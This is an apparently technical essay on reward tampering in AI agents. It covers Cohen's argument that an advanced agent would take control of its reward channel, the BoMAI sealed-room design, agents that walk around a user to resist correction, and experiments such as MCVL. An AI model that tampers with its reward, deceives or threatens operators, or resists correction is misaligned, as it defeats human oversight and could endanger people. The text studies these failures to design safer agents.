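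The agent now does best by controlling what the camera sees. The sheet of paper would keep the reward at 1 only until someone noticed and switched the agent off. Cohen's interviewers suggested that an agent might overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that this has the same weakness, because people could undo the change the next day. To keep the reward high for a very long time, the agent also has to stop people from intervening, just as Ring and Orseau's agent has to protect its code once the delusion box is running.

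More security also always has some value to the agent. If a plan reduces the chance of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent prefers that plan, however much energy it takes. People need some of that energy to grow food. Cohen and Hutter conclude in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

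### The six assumptions

Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, restates the paper's six assumptions and discusses where each might fail.

| | Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | What it concerns | A case where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person | modelling | a chess program that never has to ask what earns reward |
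| 2 | It weighs the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | planning | an agent designed to be pessimistic, or one held close to imitating people |
| 3 | It has no large bias against the proximal model in favour of the distal one | inductive bias | an agent that has only ever seen chessboards |
| 4 | It can test one model against the other at little cost | available actions and horizon | an agent that counts only its next few rewards |
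| 5 | With enough kinds of action, it can probably achieve whatever theory cannot rule out | available actions | an agent in a sealed room |
| 6 | It can beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win | planning ability | an agent no more capable than people |

The first four assumptions lead to the test with the paper, and the last two lead from the test to control of the reward channel.

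In support of Assumption 1, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to work out what raises the score and the rest to raise it. Many valuable jobs similarly require a worker to find out along the way what counts as success.

Assumption 2 is the one that most clearly requires a planner, because the agent has to compare what it gives up by running a test now with what it could do later with the result. The cleaning robot, for example, gains from trying the console once when it has a hundred shifts ahead of it. In Cohen's opposite example, one hypothesis is a billion times more probable than the other and only the next five rewards matter, so a rational agent would skip the test.

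The inductive bias in Assumption 3 is an agent's tendency to prefer some hypotheses before it has evidence for them. Cohen expects the assumption to fail for an agent that has only ever played chess. Its distal model must include a chessboard and a rule that winning brings reward. Its proximal model must include a planet, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the result. If the proximal model is 200 bits longer, AIXI's prior gives it about $10^{-60}$ of the distal model's weight, and no realistic horizon would make a test worthwhile. But an agent that works in an office already has to model cameras and computers, so its proximal model might be only a few bits longer.

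An interviewer asked whether designers could create the necessary bias by holding up false numbers during training and telling the agent to ignore them. Cohen replied that they would need a signal, such as a button, to tell the agent this. The proximal model would then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which still fits all the data but takes a little longer to describe. Repeating the trick in different ways might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it. Cohen would like people to investigate this, but the interview contains no evidence that it works.

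Assumption 5 is about what is possible. An agent that can talk to people and run programs has many ways to reach its reward channel, far more than one that can only move chess pieces. Cohen thinks designers are unlikely to foresee and block them all. Assumption 6 is that the agent would win a contest with people over its reward channel, if winning is possible. This barely applies to an agent of human ability, which people could detect and switch off.

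The essay also includes Cohen's estimates of how likely the assumptions are to fail, which are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements and are deliberately biased towards optimism. They cover extremely advanced agents whose developers are not trying to avoid the assumptions. Cohen gives a 40 percent chance that Assumption 2, about planning, fails for at least 40 percent of these agents, a 25 percent chance that Assumption 3, about bias, fails for at least 35 percent, and a 30 percent chance that Assumption 4, about tests that lose the agent little, fails for at least 30 percent. Cohen considers the other three assumptions less likely to fail, giving each at most a 15 percent chance even though the threshold for them is only a tenth of the agents or fewer.

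The argument also needs an unnumbered premise, that the agent treats reward as evidence about what its goal is. Suppose a planner has a fixed goal of clean floors and uses its observations only to learn how to clean them. It might be curious about the camera, but the result of the test would not change its goal. The 2022 paper states this restriction at the outset, so the restriction limits the argument's scope but is not a flaw.

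### How much depends on AIXI

AIXI is a poor guide to how any real machine would behave. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm, because it is only *limit-computable*. This means a computer could produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that would eventually settle on the right one, but in general there would be no way to know when the guesses had settled. The same paper describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but we can infer little from this about a machine with a limited model and a limited search.

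AIXI is also separate from the world it models. In its equation, each program takes AIXI's actions as input and computes only how the world responds. None of these programs contains AIXI itself, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. The equation therefore assumes that AIXI will keep choosing actions until step *m*. AIXI could learn that rewards fall to zero after someone smashes a computer, but it could not represent that it would no longer be choosing actions. Ring and Orseau call the separation of agent and environment a strong and unrealistic assumption. They partly removed it by moving the agent's code into the environment, although an infinitely fast machine outside the environment still runs that code.

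This gap does much more to weaken the claim that AIXI would protect itself than the claim that it would interfere with its reward. The keyboard, camera and wires are part of the environment, and AIXI can model them as well as it models anything else.

Alex Turner, a researcher who argues that trained policies do not aim at reward, raises a different objection. Turner grants that AIXI maximizes reward in theory but denies that real training approaches AIXI as agents improve. On this view, AIXI and its computable approximations use computing power inefficiently, so the methods that succeed in practice will not resemble them. This is a good reason not to treat results about AIXI as predictions about trained networks. An agent could become very capable without ever comparing all its possible plans by the reward they would bring.

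But the 2022 argument does not depend on the agent being like AIXI. Assumption 1 requires only human-level hypotheses, and a person who knew about the camera would soon think of the sheet of paper. The agent has to find only one easy test and one workable plan. Exhaustive search is not essential even in the idealized theory, since a variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own choices and still converges to AIXI's values.

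Assumption 1 also has some formal support. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to generalize to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An analyst can extract this model from the agent's policy, and the model must become more accurate as the agent improves or takes on more complex goals. So an agent trained without an explicit world model may still learn one.

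The theorem gives much less support to the other assumptions. An agent can have a predictive model without using it to rank plans by reward, and a model good enough for the agent's tasks may leave out the camera. Cohen thinks that no agent could be extremely good at earning reward in general without trying to earn it. That may be true, but it is a claim about what training produces, and the magic box does not establish it. The 2022 argument is strongest for an agent designed as a planner, with a long horizon and a goal it must infer from its rewards.

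### BoMAI, a planner in a sealed room

Two of the assumptions depend on the agent's horizon and the actions available to it, so a designer can try to make them false. Cohen and colleagues do this with BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). Like AIXI, BoMAI considers an enormous class of computable models and plans optimally, but it plans with only the most probable model instead of the whole mixture. It is safer because of where it runs and which rewards it counts.

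BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by displaying text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. In each episode, BoMAI maximizes only the reward for that episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, and by then the rewards for that episode are final. A plan to take over a power station would not increase its reward, even if the plan were certain to work. An agent in the same room that also counted rewards from later episodes could gain by persuading the operator to do something outside that raised those rewards. Without the room, the short horizon would not be enough, because an agent with a network connection might reach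 its reward channel before the episode ended.

BoMAI has to learn that influencing the outside world is useless, and it might not. In one model that fits its experience, reward is the number the operator gives, while in another it is the number that ends up in the computer's memory. The two models predict the same rewards as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But in the second model, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside that later changed the memory. This is the problem of distal and proximal models again, and this time safe behaviour depends on BoMAI choosing the distal one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a diagram of the real causal links is not enough to show that an agent will behave well, because the agent acts on its own model of those links.

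Their solution is the kind of bias that would make Assumption 3 fail. They penalize each model for the memory it uses during an episode, multiplying its prior weight by a factor $\beta$, less than 1, for each unit of memory. With $\beta$ at 0.1, ten extra units make a model ten billion times less probable at the start. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and computing what happened there between episodes, when memory use isn't penalized. In such a model, BoMAI's actions during an episode can't affect its reward through the outside world.

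Cohen and colleagues prove that, as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on such harmless models for good approaches 1. The proof assumes that the true environment is among BoMAI's models, and that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind uses more memory than the true one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from this. They also prove that the mentor's share of episodes falls towards zero over time, and that BoMAI's reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's.

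The evidence for the memory assumption is thin, as its proponents acknowledge. For each of ten simulated control tasks, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks, from 8 units for a pendulum with 3 variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. But an easier version of the walking task, also with 24 variables, needed only 400, so the required width also depends on difficulty. The width of a robot controller's network is also only a rough guide to the memory that a world model needs.

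Like AIXI, BoMAI is impossible to build, and the guarantee applies only in the long run. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument about earlier episodes. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

Even a BoMAI with a harmless model could try to influence its reward inside the room. It gains by giving answers that convince the operator, correct or not, and it could try to threaten the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider deception manageable, because people can discover a bad answer later and adjust the procedure. They doubt that a threat would be credible, because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room. In the follow-up essay, Cohen still expects few developers to use such a room unless they are specifically trying to avoid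 this failure, because the room would be hard to set up and many developers will want agents that plan over long periods.

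## Which reward the planner counts

BoMAI still maximizes the reward it observes, so its designers need a sealed room and a short horizon to keep it from gaining reward through interference. A designer can instead change how the planner scores its plans and leave it free to move around.

The planning robot preferred the console, which scored 35, to cleaning, which scored 10, because it counted the rewards that the rewritten program would give. Suppose the robot instead scores every predicted step with the current program, which gives 1 for a step of cleaning and 0 for standing at a console. Going to the console then scores 0, cleaning still scores 10, and the robot cleans. Its world model is unchanged and still correctly predicts that going to the console would bring a reward of 5 at each of the last seven steps, but that prediction no longer affects the score.

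Everitt and colleagues call this design *current-RF optimization* (RF stands for reward function) and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. Let $S_t$ be the state at step *t*, $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force at that step, and $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ the reward that this function gives to that state. At step *k*, with *m* as the last step, a planner that counts observed reward maximizes the expected value of

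$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

A current-reward-function agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The two sums differ by one subscript. In the first, a plan can raise the total by changing the states or by changing the functions that score them. In the second, today's function scores every future state, so a plan can raise the total only by leading to states that today's function scores higher.

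To compute the second sum, an agent has to apply the reward function to states it has only predicted. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can't do this, because it just receives a number after each step. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this ability *query access*. They expect that designers could convert most planning algorithms to use it fairly easily, but that model-free methods would be harder to convert.

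### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues draw *causal influence diagrams* to check that the new subscript removes the reason to tamper. In these graphs, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utilities it tries to maximize (here the rewards), and circles for everything else, such as the state of the office. A solid arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one thing can causally influence another. A dotted arrow into a square shows information the agent has when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

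An event is an *instrumental goal* if the agent can bring it about and the event raises the agent's reward. In the diagram, this requires a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forward) from a decision through the event's node to a utility. Without such a path, the agent has nothing to gain by influencing that node.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove this rule for diagrams with a single decision. One of their examples is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions, so the system may gain by changing those opinions, for instance if a more emotional user clicks more predictably.

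Their formal test considers the effect on opinions separately from everything else the posts do. Let *U* be the number of clicks when the system follows its best policy, and let *X* be the user's opinion. Then $U_{X_d}$ is the number of clicks on those same posts if the user held the opinion that some other choice of posts, *d*, would have produced. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on the user's opinion if, for every optimal policy,

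$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

The designers can remove the system's incentive to change the user's opinions by rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separate model of what the user originally liked. This works only if the model accurately predicts what the user would have clicked on originally and doesn't reflect the effects of earlier posts.

An agent may also want to influence something only for the information it provides. In an example from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an agent can gain from directly controlling a person's physical activity, but its only reason to influence the step count or the tracker's firmware is the information they carry. In a causal influence diagram, information is the only possible reason to influence a node when every path from that node to a utility passes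 through one of the agent's later decisions.

For a planner that counts observed reward, two paths lead from its first action to its next reward:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The first path runs through cleaning and the second through the console. For a current-reward-function agent, the arrow into $R_2$ comes from $\Theta_1$ instead of $\Theta_2$. A more generous $\Theta_1$ would raise the agent's score, but $\Theta_1$ was already in force before the agent acted, so no path leads to it from any action.

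### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare several agents in a small grid that contains rocks, diamonds and a goal area. An agent pushes an object by walking into it. At each step, its reward depends on what lies in the goal area and on two parameters, one for rocks and one for diamonds, each of which is either −1 or +1:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

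The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks. Three special tiles can change it. Two are parameter tiles, and stepping on one flips the matching parameter between −1 and +1. The third is the user's tile. When the agent steps there, the user corrects both parameters, so that diamonds count +1 and rocks −1. The designers are counting on the agent not to walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles. The reward for each step then depends on the function in force:

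| In the goal area | Starting function | After the user's correction | Both parameters at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The standard agent counts the reward it will observe, so it steps on the diamond tile once to set both parameters to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds alike. Visiting the user afterwards would only make rocks reduce that reward.

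A current-reward-function agent has no incentive to seek the extra reward in the last column. But its aim can change between steps, because it always plans with the reward function in force at the time. It might push rocks into the goal area, pass the user, and then clear the rocks out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call such behaviour *time-inconsistent*. They distinguish agents that account for such changes when planning (*TI-considering*) from agents that don't (*TI-ignoring*).

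The difference shows up at the user's tile, which lies directly below the agent's starting tile, with a wall to the agent's right. Suppose an agent that crosses the user's tile can have one object in the goal area for 20 steps, and walking around the tile takes two extra steps, which leaves 18. The considering agent predicts that it will go for a diamond after visiting the user. Its present reward function gives −20 for a diamond in the goal area for 20 steps. If it walks around the user, it predicts that it will still go for a rock, which scores 18 over the remaining steps. So it avoids the user, stays off the parameter tiles and gathers rocks.

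The ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions. It predicts a score of 20 for crossing the user's tile and fetching a rock, and 18 for walking around the tile first. It therefore crosses the tile, and the user corrects its reward function. At the next step, it plans with the new function and heads for a diamond. The user benefits because the agent wrongly predicted its own behaviour.

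The fourth agent learns the intended reward directly. It treats the user's real wishes as unknown and the user's correction as evidence about them. If it knows the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

| Agent | User's tile | Parameter tiles | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | has no reason to visit | sets both parameters to +1 | rocks and diamonds |
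| Current reward function, considering | walks around it | stays off them | rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring | crosses it on the way | has no reason to use them | diamonds |
| Direct learner | goes there first | learns nothing from them | diamonds |

The ignoring agent's success depends partly on the map. It has no reason to avoid the user or seek the user out, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would take rocks to the goal area for the whole episode.

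### Why a planner may resist correction

The considering agent has no wish to inflate its reward, yet it defeats its designers' attempt to correct it. Its diagram contains a longer path that explains why:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

The agent uses today's function to compute the reward $R_3$ at the end of the path, so it can't gain by changing how a given state scores. But tomorrow's function will determine tomorrow's action, which will affect the states that today's function scores. The agent does best if its later actions serve its present aim, and the simplest way to ensure this is to keep the function as it is. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would generally want to preserve their goals in this way.

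A considering version of the cleaning robot would leave the program on the console alone, but it might lock the door to keep the technician out. That would be a problem if the program rewarded the weight of dirt collected and the technician had come to correct it. The robot would also resist a vandal trying to break the program. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. They suggest that two common model-free methods, SARSA and Q-learning, may differ in the same way.

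Another approach keeps the agent's foresight but rewards it for accepting the change. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a *corrective reward* that the agent receives when its function changes. Suppose the robot expects a further reward of 8 under the old function and 3 under the new one. A corrective reward of 5 makes up the difference, so the robot neither resists the change nor tries to bring it about. The corrective reward also cancels anything the robot might gain by preparing for the new function in advance. One weakness is that an agent would not expect to lose any reward by deleting the corrective term from its own code.

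### Three assumptions behind the result

The claim that a considering agent's only interest in its reward function is to preserve it depends on three assumptions, each of which removes arrows from the diagram.

First, the reward function must be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if others can read the function and respond to it. Suppose a second robot shares its charger only with robots whose programs reward sharing. The cleaning robot could then gain, even by its current program's standards, by rewriting that program to reward sharing, because a charged battery lets it clean more.

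Second, the function must be *uninformative*, so that the agent can't learn anything from it about what will happen in the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might change its function to see how the user reacts. If the technician hurries to the third floor whenever the program changes, the robot may find out where the dirtiest rooms are.

Third, the function must be *state-based*. It should score what happens in the office, regardless of which reward function is in force. A designer could break this assumption by adding a bonus for every step on which the console runs a newer version of the program. Today's function would then reward the robot for replacing that function.

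The ignoring agent needs only the first and third assumptions. It plans as if it would never look at a later reward function, so it can't plan to learn anything from one. Under those two assumptions, it has no reason to change or protect its reward function.

### Learning what the user wants

The direct learner goes to the user because it expects to earn more reward once it knows what the user wants. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. Whichever it brings to the goal area, its expected reward is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 per step. Once the user tells it which to bring, it can earn 1 per step, so the visit is worth almost any detour.

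The agent can account for this value only if it plans with what it will know later. Everitt and colleagues warn programmers against having the agent score every plan by its best guess at the user's wishes from the evidence so far. This produces an ignoring agent, which has no reason to ask. A direct learner has to work out what it would have learned by the end of each plan and use that knowledge to score the plan. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* credits the general scheme to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 described an agent with a probability distribution over utility functions that it updates from its history of actions and observations.

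No action can change what the user really wanted, so the learner can't tamper with its own standard. It also avoids the conclusion of the magic-box argument, but only because its designer has given it a rule for how likely each piece of evidence would be if the user wanted one thing or another. A good rule would treat a number on a sheet of paper in front of the camera as no evidence of what the user wanted.

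The designer has to get this rule right, because the agent never observes the intended reward and can't check the rule against it. If the rule treats the user's corrections as random, the agent will ignore a genuine correction and remain at even odds about which reward is intended. An agent that values information may also get it by unacceptable means, such as forceful interrogation of the user, which Everitt and colleagues mention.

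A *counterfactual* agent does not need the rule to be written by hand. It scores plans with the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. In the grid, this policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the function would then have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* describes a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot earns reward for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. It gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands if it is instead rewarded for serving people who *would* have had one if it had always checked their age.

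An agent that is still learning its values can have reasons to interfere with the learning. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) observes that an agent's past values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process. It finds a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but adds that nobody yet knew of a general agent of this type. *Embedded Agency* (2019) concludes that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked" from a cruder example, in which an agent that is supposed to learn what people value gives them a drug that makes its job easier.

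### False information and modelled states

The discussion so far assumes that the reward function receives correct information about the world. A current-reward-function agent may leave the function alone and still feed it false information. If today's program rewards the reading on the scale under the dustbin, the agent can score well under that program by pressing on the scale.

In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent and the reward function see only four tiles near the agent. The agent can add a fake diamond to this view by visiting a certain tile, as if taping a small picture to a camera lens. The fake diamonds stay in view as the agent moves. To get the most reward, the agent covers all four tiles with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. In the diagram, the path runs from the action to the relation between world and observation, then to the observation and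 the reward, without passing through the reward function.

The agent has a stronger reason to tamper if the reward function has its own camera, because faking the observations from a shared camera also blinds the agent, as with the delusion box.

One remedy is a reward function that takes in the whole history of actions and observations. Dewey calls an agent with such a function an *observation-utility maximizer*, and *Embedded Agency* notes how suddenly the wireheading problem disappears with this design. The function can withhold reward from any history that includes a visit to the picture tile. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, since the function can reward only that policy. But a designer who could write down that policy could program the agent to follow it. A useful function would recognize a finished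 task however the agent completed it, and the proof doesn't show how to build one.

The other remedy is to score the state of the world as the agent models it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) starts with an example. Hibbard's dogs are out of sight, but Hibbard believes they are resting in the kitchen and is content that they are reasonably happy. That judgement comes from a mental model informed by observations. An agent could likewise learn a model of its environment and then compute its utility from variables in the model. A picture taped to the lens would change what the agent sees without changing how many diamonds it believes are in the goal area.

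Hibbard works through a small world with three hidden on-off variables, which usually step through a cycle of seven patterns. Each step has a 1 percent chance of a slip, in which one variable takes the wrong value. The agent observes two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its two observations with any values, which makes this a simple delusion box. Overwriting them earns no points, because the score depends on the third variable, and it prevents the agent from noticing slips. The chance that the cycle runs for 50 steps without a slip is only about 60 percent, so the agent leaves its observations alone.

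This proof depends heavily on the agent's need for fresh information. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to observe, and would have no reason either to deceive itself or to avoid doing so. Hibbard demonstrates the approach with examples but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The approach also requires the designer to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. If the utility function refers to the health of John Smith, the agent has to find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and to health, and it may fail. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the need to specify the utility function by hand as the main drawback of such agents, and proposes that the agent use its reward signal as evidence about the true utility function.

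Retraining an agent's model can also change what its reward function rewards. Suppose the model represents 90 percent confidence that the floor is clean as the pair (0.9, 0.1), with the first number standing for "clean". After retraining, the model might put "dirty" first and represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would then reward the opposite of what it rewarded before. An agent that takes this change into account when planning may try to stop its model from being retrained, even when retraining would improve the model's predictions, while an agent that ignores the change has no such reason to interfere.

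The reward function also has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misreads some of them, the planner can look for actions that lead to those beliefs, much as it went to stand at the striped curtain. Everitt and colleagues think this problem can be solved in principle, because the beliefs of an agent that doesn't tamper with its model keep a stable relation to the world.

### What a diagram leaves out

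A missing path rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that one is possible, because an arrow means that one thing *can* depend on another. If the buttons on the console are dead, the robot would gain nothing by pressing them, even though the diagram may still contain the path from its action to the program and on to the reward. An agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state also has no reason to change it. *Agent Incentives* proves that for every diagram with a suitable path, at least one set of numbers produces an incentive, but the numbers in a particular office may not.

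Diagrams also don't measure how strong an incentive is. The same graph describes a console that gives a reward of 5 per step and one that gives 5,000. Whoever draws the diagram must already know what can influence what, and *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that causal relations that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram. A forgotten arrow can make a design look safe. For example, if nobody thinks of the second robot that reads reward programs, the diagram will show the program as private.

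A correct diagram shows which actions would increase reward, but a planner with a short horizon or a poor search may not find them. A planner may also interfere when the diagram shows no incentive to, because any planner, like BoMAI, acts on its own model of what causes reward. A current-reward-function agent with a wrong model might disable the console because it mistakes the console for a source of dust.

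Accidents of this sort and side effects don't count as instrumental goals. The cleaning robot can knock the console over on its way to a dirty corner without having any use for a broken console. And a planner that applies its current reward function will recycle the same dirt all day if that function rewards it.

### Tests in trained agents

Everitt and colleagues tried the current-reward idea in a version of the grid where the agent could push words that set the rules, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The initial rule rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word and collect rocks. The alternative agent learned separate value functions for rocks in the goal area and for diamonds, and followed the one that matched the current rule. It left the word alone and earned less observed reward, but was much better at collecting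 diamonds. This agent was model-free, so the idea doesn't require a planner. However, the researchers had to tell the agent how the words described the reward and divide the task into rocks and diamonds in advance.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* tests the idea more generally. Its method, MCVL, uses the idea to decide which experiences an agent learns from. When the reward from an experience differs noticeably from the agent's prediction, MCVL makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of further updates (5,000 by default in the grids). Only one copy learns from the new experience. MCVL then uses the agent's current reward model and value function to score how each copy would behave, and discards the experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

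In the version of rocks and diamonds used to test MCVL, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Ordinary learners exploited the switch. MCVL rejected the experiences that led to this behavior and did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. It had similar success in three other grids and with three simulated robots. One robot was an arm that could earn a bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps, as if pressing a hidden button.

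Looking ahead was essential, because a check that compared the agent before and after a single update didn't reliably stop the exploit. The agent's behaviour changed only once its value function rated the exploit higher, and by then the exploit also scored higher in the comparison.

A simpler version uses the current reward function without any check. The researchers trained a reward model on early data, froze it, and had the agent learn from its predictions instead of the observed rewards. This agent matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. It failed badly in a task where the frozen model was wrong about a penalty. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent exploited errors in the frozen model until its predicted return was far above anything achievable, while its real performance collapsed. Using the current reward function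 removes the gain from changing it, but the agent can still learn to exploit its errors.

In a tomato-watering task that tests false inputs, stepping on a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. MCVL resisted the bucket only because the researchers gave it a model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes. This supports Hibbard's proposal to score the modelled state, but a real agent would have to learn such a model. In most of the other tasks, MCVL also used the true simulator to compare its two copies. A learned model worked as well in the one simple grid where the researchers tried it.

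MCVL also needs early data that contain no successful exploits. Without such data, it behaved like the ordinary learner, although in one grid 300 training steps in a safe version were enough. The simulated robots could use data from random movements, which rarely triggered the bonus. The checks made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

MCVL's guarantee depends on the same early data. If the agent's score for every relevant policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, MCVL will reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$. But if the early data teach the agent to value the wrong thing, its scores are wrong from the start, and the researchers warn that the method can then entrench bad preferences. An agent that first learned to value rocks could reject the experiences that would have taught it to gather diamonds, much as the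 considering agent walks around the user.

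## Why a model-free policy can leave such facts unused

A designer has to change how a planner scores plans to stop it from acting on what its model contains about the console. A robot trained by model-free learning may roll past the console without that change, even if its network represents exactly what the console does. Training changes the robot's behaviour only when rewards arrive, and so far all its rewards have come from cleaning. But once the robot gets a reward from the console, the same training can turn it towards the console very quickly.

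### A policy-gradient update

*Policy-gradient* methods train a policy directly, by making an action more likely when it earned more than usual. In the simplest case, the policy stores one number $\theta(a)$, called a *logit*, for each action, and the *softmax* function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b)}}$$

Suppose the cleaning robot makes one choice at the start of each ten-step shift. It either cleans, for a return of 10, or goes to the console, for a return of 35. It picks an option at random according to these probabilities and receives the return *G*. The algorithm subtracts *V*, the robot's average return, and adjusts the logit of every option *b*:

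$$\theta(b) \leftarrow \theta(b) + \eta\,(G - V)\,(1_b - \pi(b))$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $1_b$ is 1 for the option the robot chose and 0 for the other. If the return was above average, the robot becomes more likely to choose that option again.

The robot doesn't take every option equally often, so the average adjustment depends on the probabilities too. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the average direction for a single choice, where $Q(a)$ is the expected return from option *a*:

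$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(a)} = \pi(a)\,\bigl(Q(a) - V\bigr)$$

If the robot goes to the console once in a million shifts, its average return is almost exactly 10, and the gradient towards the console is 0.000001 × (35 − 10) = 0.000025. If it went there every other shift, its average return would be 22.5 and the gradient would be 0.5 × (35 − 22.5) = 6.25, which is 250,000 times as large.

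The formula has no term for what the network has stored about consoles. A robot that has memorized the console's manual gets the same update as one that has never seen the manual, as long as both are equally likely to go to the console. The average of 0.000025 comes from about one shift in a million in which the robot earns 25 more than usual. In the other shifts it cleans, earns its usual 10 and learns almost nothing.

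Mei and colleagues prove that this kind of training eventually finds the best action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's shortfall after *t* updates is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where *c* is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If the best action starts at one in a million, this bound is uninformative for at least the first trillion updates, although actual progress can be much faster. The proof also assumes exact gradients, which include the return from every action, even those the robot hasn't tried. A real robot has only the returns it has sampled. Turner objects for a similar reason, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, to using such theorems to predict wireheading.

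Knowledge can still affect learning by changing $\pi(a)$, because a network computes its action probabilities from its input and parameters. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it can make a model hack more or less often. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen language models learned to hack coding problems very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. A network also uses the same parameters in many situations, so rewarding it for changing one console could make it more likely to change another that it has never touched.

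### A Q-learning update

*Q-learning* stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state $s'$, the algorithm makes one correction:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The new estimate combines the reward just received with the best estimate already stored for the next state.

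Suppose the robot reaches the console in three moves, from the dock to the corridor, then to the doorway, then to the console. For simplicity, we set $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 1, count the seven steps after the rewrite as one action worth 35, and ignore what the robot could earn by turning back. Cleaning has a stored value of 10. The robot sometimes explores by taking random actions, and these occasionally lead it all the way to the console.

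| Completed trips | Leave the dock | Go on from the corridor | Go through the doorway | Rewrite the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
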